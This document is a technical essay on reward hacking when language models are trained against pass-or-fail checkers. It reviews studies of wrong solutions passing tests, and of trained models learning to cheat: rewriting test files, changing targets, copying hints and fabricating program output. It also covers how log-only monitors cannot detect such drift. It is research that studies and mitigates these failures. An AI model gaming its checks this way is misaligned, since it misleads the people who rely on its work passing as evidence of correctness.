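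A checker that returns 0 or 1 has no higher scores to find. Suppose that it accepts every correct response, that each attempt by the policy is correct with probability $p$, and that a wrong response passes with probability $e$. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a passing response is correct:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,e}$$

Let $e$ be 5%. If a model solves 30% of tasks, another 3.5% of its responses pass by mistake, so about 90% of its passing responses are correct. If it solves only 5%, another 4.75% pass by mistake, and only about 51% of its passing responses are correct. The tests are equally good in both cases, but the weaker model produces more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so wrong answers make up a larger share of its passes.

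More sampling changes neither figure, as long as the tasks are equally hard. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a wrong answer can tie with a right one but can't score higher. Someone who samples until a response passes gets a random draw from the policy's passing responses, whether it takes one attempt or a thousand. If a checker wrongly accepts one response in a thousand and the policy is right 30% of the time, only about 0.3% of passes are wrong. By contrast, when a reward model overrated one response in a thousand, best-of-1000 sampling returned such a response 63% of the time.

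### The best policy under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the policy instead of filtering its output, but the RLVR objective has its optimum in the same place. Take a reward $R(x,y)$ of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and define a new policy by reweighting the starting model:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt gives

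$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

The factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is the same for every accepted response, right or wrong. The optimal policy therefore produces accepted responses more often, but the ratio of right to wrong among them stays the same as in the starting model. For the model that starts with 5% correct responses and 4.75% accepted errors, the factor is about 148 when β is 0.2. After rescaling, the policy gives 48% correct responses and 46% accepted errors, both almost ten times their starting rates. The average reward is 94%, nearly twice the accuracy.

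This optimum has no peak after which more optimisation does harm, unlike the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Lowering β raises accuracy on every prompt where the starting model gives some correct responses and some rejected ones. But if the starting model never answers a prompt correctly, every response that passes is an accepted error. Training can then push the reward on that prompt towards 1 while accuracy stays at zero, which is reward hacking in the sense used here.

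As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on accepted responses. If the starting pass rate is $q$, each accepted response becomes $1/q$ times as likely, so the KL divergence from the starting model is $\ln(1/q)$. This is 2.3 nats for a prompt with a 10% pass rate and 4.6 nats for one with a 1% pass rate. Moving further from the starting model cannot raise the reward, so the objective does not favor it, though real training does not always stop at this optimum.

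### Resampling against unit tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) compared models under repeated sampling, the strongest being GPT-4o. Many researchers at the time hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its program passed the tests. The study used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. The few original tests for each exercise served as the checker, and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ served as the standard of correctness. The study collected at least 200 samples per task from each model on HumanEval+, including 1,000 from Cohere's Command Light, which often failed to produce any passing program, and 50 per task on MBPP+.

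Weaker models had a larger share of programs that passed the original tests but failed the expanded suite. The relationship was close to linear across several model families. In one exercise, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. The original tests accepted a program that also cut off the numbers' decimals, because those tests contained only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues conclude from this that if a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt exceeds a weak model's accuracy among its passing programs, no number of attempts lets the weak model catch up. Several models in the study could never have matched GPT-4o this way. The team speculates that weaker models' passing programs are wrong more often because these models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. That may be true, but by Bayes' rule the same trend would appear even if every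 model's wrong programs passed equally often.

They then added a penalty for errors. A correct program earned 1, an incorrect program that passed lost between 0 and 8, and a task with no passing program after $K$ attempts scored zero. With a penalty of 4, the best $K$ was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the score did not penalize computation. With a high enough penalty, the best $K$ was zero. At low penalties, the best $K$ was much higher for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain why.

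Because tasks differ in difficulty, there can be a limit on useful attempts even though sampling leaves the mix unchanged. The team also built a theoretical model with values from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and each attempt at them has an 87% chance of being correct. The other 42% are hard, and the chance is 13%. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. On these figures, 96% of passing programs are correct on easy tasks, but only 37% on hard ones.

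Across both kinds of task, 84% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are correct. A failed attempt raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, so only 58% of passes on the second attempt are correct, and only 42% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average. For each task, the share of passing programs that are correct stays the same across attempts, but tasks where that share is low make up more of those still unsolved. Sampling until every task has a passing program would leave 28% of tasks with a wrong program.

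The same effect matters for training data. Developers who keep sampling solutions to their hardest problems until one passes will collect a growing proportion of wrong solutions that the checker accepted.

### How many passing solutions are wrong

Since 2025, several teams have measured the errors that checkers accept in larger pieces of software. Many used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model submits a patch (a set of code changes), which counts as a fix if it passes the project's own tests.

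SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the full test suites, then inspected a sample of the patches that behaved differently from the human fix. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write stronger tests and ran them on patches from 30 leading agents.

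Two other studies examined tasks built for training, where a wrong answer that passes is rewarded or added to the training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran patches from public training sets alongside the reference fix and had language models judge the differences. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, sampled patches from a 9-billion-parameter model on tasks from the SWE-Gym collection. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke existing behaviour.

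| Study | Passing patches examined | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified | 7.8% by the full test suites; about 11% after inspection |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 patches on SWE-bench Verified | 19.8% |
| Rajan | 873 patches in the training data of an open coding agent | 6.9% |
| Rajan | 485 patches from a second training set, R2E-Gym | 5.4% |
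| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854 distinct patches on SWE-Gym tasks | 26.1% |

These shares differ partly because the studies used different models and tasks and defined wrong answers differently. In the first of Rajan's training sets, 19.4% of the patches gave a different result from the reference fix on a case described in the issue. The main reviewing model judged only about a third of those to be wrong fixes. Most of the rest differed in harmless ways, such as the order of items in the output. No human checked these verdicts, and a second model put the share of wrong fixes higher.

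Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8% figure, which falls to about 15% if the 53 tasks are excluded. They call 53 in 500 a false-negative rate, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that it is the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to block wrong patches failed on the reference fix.

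The same problem affects the standard that Stroebl and colleagues used. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a single-author study separate from the SWE-Gym audit, trained a small model on MBPP with the original tests as the reward. It then examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests from MBPP+. Only 47.6% were verifiably wrong. Many of the others failed because an extra test was faulty, used an invalid input or timed out. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 tasks on which every program that passed the original tests failed the larger suite, which reduces this problem but probably does not eliminate it.

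Other choices lower the estimates. The SWE-Gym audit counts only damage to existing behaviour, so it misses incomplete fixes, and it left another 37.3% of passing patches undetermined. But when two of its authors checked 15 of the supposed errors without seeing the verdicts, one agreed with the audit on 10 and the other on 12.

The highest figures come from tests aimed at individual patches and from human review. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system that writes new tests for the requirements a particular patch may violate. Rajan reports that it refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told who wrote them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the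 maintainers accepting only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had merged. Some of these rejections were for poor code quality, so the result is a better measure of the whole specification gap than of the rate of wrong answers.

Some audits count faulty tasks instead of wrong patches. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the reference fix still got full marks with one piece removed on 36 of 106 tasks in a benchmark called DeepSWE. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken, but many of the broken tasks reject correct work. Tests that check too little were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to OpenAI's agents and 9.4% according to its human reviewers.

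Such counts show for how many tasks some wrong answer would pass, but not how often a policy gives one. They also depend on how thorough the search is. In Rajan's study, an older Claude model found wrong answers that passed for 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and a newer one for 57.8%.

### Where the simple formula fails

The formula for the binary case needs $e$, the share of wrong answers that pass, but most of these studies measure the share of passes that are wrong. Developers can lower $e$ by adding tests. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, added 430,215 correctness tests to a collection of competitive programming problems before training on it. The benefit of added tests depends on how many problems the model solves. Suppose new tests cut $e$ from 8% to 2%. For a model that solves 5% of the problems, the share of passes that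 are correct would rise from 40% to 72%. For a model that solves 30%, it would rise only from 84% to 96%.

In the SWE-Gym audit, Zhang and colleagues grouped tasks by how many of eight attempts passed. Wrong patches made up between 19% and 36% of the passing ones in every group. Their share was not much smaller on tasks that the model usually solved, as it would have been if $e$ were the same for every task.

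If a quarter of passing patches are wrong at every pass rate, then about 3% of wrong patches pass on tasks with one pass in eight attempts, and about 64% pass on tasks with seven. These figures are rough because the audit counted each distinct patch only once. A likely explanation for the difference is that the pass count includes the wrong patches that the tests accept. A task with weak tests looks easy because almost anything passes, so a high pass rate can reflect a bad checker as well as a capable model.

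In Zhang's MBPP experiment, accepted errors also clustered on particular tasks. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and measured, among those that passed the original tests, the share that failed the extra ones. That share was above zero for 77 of the 250 training tasks. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those 77 tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. An average value of $e$ therefore describes few tasks. Because errors cluster, developers can find most of the weak checkers with a small sample before training.

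### Random noise and fixed errors

Some graders make errors at random. If a judge approves 5% of wrong answers by chance, independently each time, requiring it to approve an answer three times in a row would reduce that rate to about one in 8,000. Training also averages out some of these errors, since a response rewarded by luck once will probably not be rewarded the next time. Zhang cites experiments by Plesner and co-authors in which random errors in up to 15% of verdicts reduced RLVR's performance only slightly.

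A deterministic checker does not make errors of this kind, apart from accidents such as a timeout on a busy machine. If a wrong program passes once, it will pass and earn the full reward every time the policy writes it. The 5% in the formula then depends on which wrong answers the policy tends to write rather than on random errors in checking, so rerunning the tests does not reduce it.

A deterministic checker removes random label noise, but training can still favor wrong answers that the checker always accepts. The pass-or-fail reward limits this because a wrong answer can never get a higher reward than a correct one. As long as training only reweights answers the starting model produces, the share of wrong answers among a task's passes stays the same. That share could be 10% on a task the model often solves and about half on one it rarely solves.

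## How training changes the share of wrong answers that pass

Gradient training changes the policy's parameters in small steps rather than reweighting finished answers one at a time. A step can favour wrong answers that pass the checker over right answers, or the reverse, even though both earn the same reward.

The simplest case has one prompt and three possible responses: a correct one, an accepted error and one that fails. Suppose the policy stores a separate score for each, with higher scores meaning higher probabilities. Each update raises the score of a passing response in proportion to how often the policy already gives it, so the more common passing response's score rises faster. If the accepted error starts at 10% and the correct response at 30%, the error's share of passing responses falls during training. If the starting figures are swapped, its share rises, but the reward follows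 the same curve.

In a language model, responses also share parameters, so an update that reinforces one response changes the probability of others. Some researchers have found that the trained model only keeps the starting model's wrong answers that pass the checker, and others that training makes such answers more common.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues analyse the general case with the same three groups: correct responses ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected responses ($N$). They write $p=p_G+p_H$ for the pass rate and $q=p_H/p$ for the share of passes that are wrong. Besides assuming no false rejections, they let the policy follow the exact gradient of the reward in infinitely small steps, so $p$ can never fall. Correctness can, because $p_G=p(1-q)$ and therefore

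$$\dot p_G=(1-q)\,\dot p-p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot marks a rate of change. The first term is the gain from more responses passing, and the second is the loss from a growing share of errors among them. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever $p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$. If the pass rate climbs from 60% to 70% while the wrong share climbs from 20% to 40%, for example, correct responses drop from 48% to 42%.

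To find out when the wrong share grows, they use the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the log probability of each group, written $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$. The ratio of accepted errors to correct responses then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G}=p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

The second term in the brackets is "hack bias". Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the passes, so this term is never negative and tends to grow as they become more common. The first term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", can have either sign, and is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. Suppose rejected answers tend to be long, correct ones shorter and accepted errors shortest. A policy that learns to write shorter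 answers will then pass more often, partly by giving more accepted errors.

In the three-response example, leakage is −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the wrong share grows only if it is already above one half. Shared parameters can move that threshold. Moya and colleagues built a small artificial problem with eight prompts, where they could compute every gradient exactly, and started each run with two thirds of responses passing. When 10% of the passes were wrong at the start, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. When they kept the starting share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses, correctness declined early, late or not at all depending on those features, so the starting share alone does not determine the outcome.

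Moya and colleagues also tested a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, giving a 12-digit answer, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so copying the hint earned the reward. They first showed the model examples of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning. On test prompts, the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% and correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern.

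This is a clear case of reward hacking, produced by a deterministic checker with a pass-or-fail reward. But the set-up made it likely, because the model had learned the exploit from demonstrations, every prompt allowed it, and 56% of passing answers were already wrong before reinforcement learning began.

### Evidence that training inherits errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, corrupted the rewards of the model Qwen3 8B during training on the MBPP programming exercises. In their main experiment, each group of responses had a fixed probability, the noise rate, of having all its test results inverted. Late in training, the average validation score was within one percentage point of the score from clean training at noise rates up to 20%, and about two points lower at 30%. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval at 20% noise that runs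 from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Training tolerates this noise because the average advantage still points the right way. Inverting a whole group's rewards reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If that happens with probability $\epsilon$, the average advantage is $(1-2\epsilon)$ times the clean one, so 20% noise leaves 60% of the signal. Noise in individual responses' rewards seemed to do more damage. At a 10% rate, the best score for Qwen3 8B was 0.864, compared with 0.900 for clean training, though the lower figure comes from only two runs.

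Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a more general theory of such noise. They summarise a checker by Youden's index, $J$, which is the fraction of correct responses it accepts minus the fraction of wrong ones it accepts. If $w$ is the probability that the policy answers wrongly, their model of training gives

$$\dot w=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. A checker that accepts 90% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones has $J=0.6$, and the model predicts that training will eventually eliminate wrong answers. A lower positive $J$ only makes this take longer. With a negative $J$, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues observed the same switch at $J=0$ when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial noise.

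Neither result transfers directly to a fixed checker. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise every time a prompt came up, and they say their experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Rad and colleagues' theory assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of passing, which is not true of a deterministic program. If a wrong response always passes, comparing it with correct responses gives $J=0$ at best, and a negative $J$ if the checker rejects some correct ones, so the theory predicts no recovery. The theory predicts that training will remove wrong answers as a class only because it assumes that none of them is a reliable source of reward.

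Zhang's experiment avoids this problem because it used the persistent errors of a real test suite. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps with the original MBPP tests as the reward, then repeated the training with the larger MBPP+ tests, keeping the tasks, random seeds and computation the same. Zhang ran each version five times, without a KL penalty. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the larger tests. On held-out tasks, which Zhang always scored with the larger tests, the models trained on the original tests finished 0.20 points behind those trained on the larger ones. The upper confidence limit for this gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang fixed in advance.

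The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. It was also flat in one of two other model families and fell in the other. It did not grow when training was extended to 800 steps either. Training did have opportunities to reinforce these programs. In about 12% of the groups where anything passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to suspect code.

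Zhang also sampled programs from the models before training. For 9 of the 11 most persistent errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among passing programs before training as after. Zhang concludes that the tests selected errors the models already made, and that training did not teach new ones.

This is the best evidence for inheritance, but it comes from small models and short runs. Training raised held-out MBPP scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be a quarter or more of the benefit. Models trained on the original tests scored 1.6 points lower than the others on held-out tasks where the original tests were weak. Five tasks account for most of that difference, and it did not replicate cleanly in the other model families.

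### Evidence that training multiplies errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) started with a checker that was always right about sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, then introduced one kind of error at a time. They trained two models, with 7 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final performance, which agrees with Plesner and Rad. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a certain format had much the same effect, because the policy learned to avoid that format.

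Accepting wrong answers was worse. One checker passed any answer close enough to the true sum, and by about step 50 nearly all of the policy's wrong answers had become close enough to pass. Almost every response then earned the same reward, so the advantages shrank towards zero and accuracy stopped improving well below the level that clean training reached.

Two other checkers passed any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy again levelled off too low. The policies opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the policies wrote something resembling a program and made up its output instead of doing the working that produced right answers.

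A checker's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few of the starting model's wrong answers, because the policy learned to produce the kind of wrong answer that passed. In one comparison, training only plateaued with a checker that accepted errors on both sides of the true answer, but collapsed with one that accepted errors on a single side, even though the second checker made strictly fewer mistakes.

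The errors in that study were artificial and easy to trigger. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to a programming agent's work. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it submits two files, one with the solution and one with the test. It can pass by solving the problem, by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. Khalifa and colleagues could measure true success exactly by scoring solutions against the original problem, but they did not use that score in training.

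When eight models were trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the rest improved at the task. The other models were then fine-tuned on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. These had been filtered to keep only solutions that passed the test, a common way to clean such data, but 1.2% of them had passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, cheated in 80–90% of responses, and in over 96% at the final evaluation. Some models stopped producing correct solutions they had previously been able to find.

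A follow-up varied the share of cheating examples in a dataset of 2,000. Cheating started earlier when the share was larger. One small model's final cheating rate was about 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%. Another's was about 19% with the smallest share and 45–52% with the larger ones. The starting model also mattered, since Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated when trained on data with the same 1.2% share of cheating examples.

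*Countdown-Code* therefore shows that training amplified a habit that was already present, though rare. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes the same environment with cheating in 10% of the demonstrations. Training on the test result alone quickly led the model to exploit the test. A second reward learned from the demonstrations, despite its weaknesses, supplied information about intent that the test lacked. Adding it kept cheating rare and brought accuracy close to that of a policy trained on the true score.

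### The same wrong answer on many prompts

These studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why some found inheritance and others amplification. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated one possible cause, the number of prompts that accept the same wrong answer.

The task was to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts. The policy was a tiny transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 100,000 parameters. It could answer only with one of the 100 two-digit strings, so the probability of every response could be calculated at every step instead of estimated from samples. For each prompt, the checker accepted the right product and one wrong string. The conditions ranged from a different wrong string for each prompt to the same one for all 64. The checker's error rate was the same in every condition.

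Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and its "hack fraction" was 0.128. The hack fraction is the chance that a passing answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. Averaging over prompts matters because the share of wrong answers among all passes pooled together can change even if the share on each prompt stays the same. Training raises the pass rate most on hard prompts, where more of the passes are wrong, and in this environment that alone would raise the pooled share by 0.057.

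Pure reweighting would have left the hack fraction at 0.128. Instead, it ended at 0.025 when each wrong string worked on one prompt and at 0.160 when a single string worked on all of them. Accuracy rose in both conditions, to 0.974 in the first and 0.840 in the second.

The cause is that prompts share parameters. Suppose the checker accepts "37" for every multiplication problem. Each time the policy gives that answer, the update makes it more likely on the other 63 prompts as well. If only 7 × 8 accepts it, the other prompts penalise it, and those penalties carry over to 7 × 8. In the simplest version of Li and colleagues' analysis, the push on the wrong answer relative to the right one is roughly

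$$\kappa\,p_h\,(u-\bar V),$$

where $p_h$ is the probability of the wrong answer, $\kappa$ measures how strongly an update on one prompt affects another, $u$ is the fraction of prompts that accept the answer and $\bar V$ is the current pass rate. An error that works on half the prompts gets a push upwards while the policy passes less than half the time, and downwards after that.

An error has more room to grow if the model is likely to make it on prompts where the checker accepts it. Li and colleagues caution that this formula captures only one of the ways prompts influence each other, and that the other effects are about as large.

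A control experiment supports the explanation. When each prompt had its own copy of the network, with all copies starting from the same parameters, the number of prompts accepting an error no longer mattered. With the universal error, the separate copies reached an accuracy of 0.959.

The evidence for amplification at 0.160 is weaker than the evidence for suppression at 0.025. Of the ten runs with a universal error, five ended with hack fractions of 0.08 or less, four between 0.14 and 0.22, and one at 0.56. The median final hack fraction is below the starting value, and the one collapsed run raises the mean considerably. A larger learning rate made amplification unmistakable in the changes in hack fraction from each run's starting value.

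| Learning rate | Each error accepted on one prompt | One error accepted on all prompts | Runs in which the universal error grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 | 10 of 10 |

Errors that passed the checker everywhere always did better than errors that passed only once, but whether either kind became more common depended on the learning rate. For the error that passed everywhere, the last three learning rates all brought the reward to almost exactly 1, so a developer choosing between them by reward alone could not have told a slight change from near-total failure.

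A KL penalty did not reliably help, because it pulls the policy back towards the starting model's mixture of right and wrong passing answers. When each error worked on only one prompt, a strong penalty cancelled the suppression of these errors and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

Li and colleagues suggest that this explains the conflicting results. The weak tests in Zhang's experiment accept different wrong programs on different tasks, while rewriting the test file in *Countdown-Code* works on every problem, as do the trigger words that Egashira and colleagues used. The explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has measured how widely the accepted errors apply in those larger models. It also leaves some results unexplained. Zhang found that errors held steady instead of declining as they did in the multiplication task. "Certainly" and "python" worked equally widely, but only one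 destroyed accuracy, so an error's effect also depends on what else the policy changes to produce it. A universal exploit also cannot spread if the policy never tries it, as with most of Khalifa's models before fine-tuning.

Training against a fixed checker still pushes the policy towards wrong answers that pass, but the push is weaker and less predictable than with a learned reward model. A wrong answer can never earn more reward than a right one, so the drift depends on how common passing errors already are, how easily the policy learns them and how far learning them on one prompt affects its answers to others. The drift also fades as the pass rate approaches 100%, because there is then almost no difference in reward to learn from. This can happen when nearly all the passing answers are wrong, and nothing in the reward would then bring the correct answers back.

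### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot reliably detect the drift from the logs alone, even if they include every prompt, response, reward and gradient. Suppose the same checker is used in two worlds, one where every response it accepts is correct and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so with the same random choices it samples the same responses and makes the same updates in both. A monitor that sees only the logs must therefore raise an alarm in both worlds or in neither.

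Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong is not enough to identify them. For any accepted response, some assignment of right and wrong is consistent with the record and makes the monitor's verdict on that response wrong at least half the time. A method that uses only the record, such as the KL penalty, also cannot be guaranteed to reduce errors without reducing correct responses, because the two groups could be swapped without changing the record.

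These limits on guarantees apply only to monitors with no other knowledge of the task. A programmer who reads a response and knows what the code should do has information that the record lacks. Moya and colleagues add such information through audits, each of which reveals whether one accepted response is correct.

Their correction uses the audited errors to estimate which change in the parameters would make accepted errors more likely. It removes any part of that change that would alter the overall pass rate, then moves the policy the opposite way. For a small enough step, the probability that accepted errors lose goes to correct responses. If the developer audits only a quarter of accepted responses, the correction counts each error found four times, which keeps the estimate right on average but makes it noisier.

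In the digit-replacement task, ordinary training had ended at 2.2% correct. Training with this correction reached 97.2% when every accepted response was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. The second figure is more useful, because a developer who could audit everything could use the audits as the reward. Each run sampled only 320 responses, so a quarter of the accepted ones was at most about 80.

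The task was easy for the method, though, because the audits were always right and one easily recognised exploit accounted for most of the errors. A large programming dataset might contain many unrelated kinds of error, and a sample could miss the rare ones. The step that protects the pass rate may also matter little. In another version of the experiment, a simpler correction without that step reached 98.9%, compared with 98.1% with it.

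Audits can also guide repairs to the checker, but the multiplication task shows that patches removing the same number of errors can affect accuracy differently. Li and colleagues trained a starting model that made two kinds of accepted error, one string that passed on all 64 prompts and a separate string for each prompt. They compared a patch that made the checker reject the universal string with one that made it reject all the separate strings. Each patch eliminated 64 combinations of prompt and wrong answer. After training at the lower of two learning rates, accuracy was 0.987 with the first patch and 0.909 with the second. At the higher rate, accuracy averaged 38 points higher with the first patch (95% interval 22 to 55), and it was higher in nine of ten runs. The checker's reward was at least 0.973 under either patch at both learning rates.

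## Pushing answers beyond the cases the checks were written for

Many of the wrong answers described so far that checkers accepted were ones the starting model already gave occasionally. Optimisation can also lead a policy to produce answers unlike any the checker's designers had in mind, for which passing the check no longer indicates correctness. This is extremal Goodhart, and both of its forms apply to checkers.

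A proxy can oversimplify the goal and still work in ordinary cases. Suppose an engineer writes twenty tests for a function, and a typical wrong program fails on 30% of inputs. Such a program passes all twenty tests with probability $0.7^{20}$, about one in 1,250, so the tests look strict. But a program that stores the twenty expected outputs and returns them passes every time, and it can be wrong on every other input.

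The second is a change of regime, where the relation between proxy and goal switches at some point. For example, a checker that treats two lengths as equal when they differ by less than a billionth works well for lengths near 1. If every length in an answer is below a billionth, it treats them all as equal.

### Errors in the tail of an unlimited score

When a score has no upper limit, a few very large errors can outweigh everything else. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is a response's true usefulness and $X$ is the error. They find that whether a KL penalty controls such errors depends on whether $X$ is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve.

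Their proof constructs a policy that earns a huge reward while hardly changing. Take the responses that the starting model gives and that score above some high threshold $t$. Raise their total probability to $c/t$, and leave the rest in their old proportions. The average reward rises by roughly $c$ or more, at a cost of about

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

Suppose that $c=10$ and the reward has the heavy tail $P(U>t)=t^{-3}$. With a threshold of 1,000, the new policy gives a response above the threshold 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.16 nats. With a threshold of one million, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats, and the gain in reward is still at least 10. With the light tail $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$, the same construction gives a divergence of about 10 nats however high the threshold is.

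In the heavy-tailed case, a policy can have an average reward as high as one likes while behaving almost exactly like the starting model, and so be no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove only that such policies exist. Training might not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best policy as useful as one likes.

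They then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Making 1% of outputs the best text they found would have required about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

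Gao and colleagues, however, saw usefulness fall in their experiments with learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and usefulness are not independent in practice, so that whatever makes a reward model overrate a response also tends to make the response worse. Light tails therefore don't guarantee that optimising a learned reward is safe.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study selection instead of training. They keep only the candidates that score highest on a measure $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is an independent error, and calculate the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among them. Selecting more strictly is useless if this correlation falls to zero, which they call the weak Goodhart's law, and harmful if it turns negative, which they call the strong law.

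Normally distributed errors give only a very weak version, in which the correlation fades extremely slowly. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, the average goal first rises with stricter selection and then falls back to where it began. The reason is that a larger power-law error also tends to overshoot by more. If the density of the errors falls as $x^{-\beta}$, a candidate with true value $g$ that clears a high threshold $m$ has an average score of

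$$m+\frac{m-g}{\beta-2}.$$

With $m=10$ and $\beta=4$, worthless candidates that clear the threshold average 15, and perfect ones average 14.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from such cases. By this rule, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive even if the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

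*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. In one of its heavy-tailed examples, the goal falls towards its minimum as selection gets stricter, and falls faster when the tail is lighter. Tail thickness is therefore not enough to predict the damage.

### What a ceiling on the reward removes

None of these failures can raise a pass-or-fail reward without limit, because no response scores more than 1. Once a response passes, making it more extreme adds no reward. A response that the policy gives 1% of the time adds at most 0.01 to the average, so a rare exploit cannot produce a high average reward. More generally, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average of a reward between 0 and 1 cannot rise by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so raising it by 0.5 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.5 nats.

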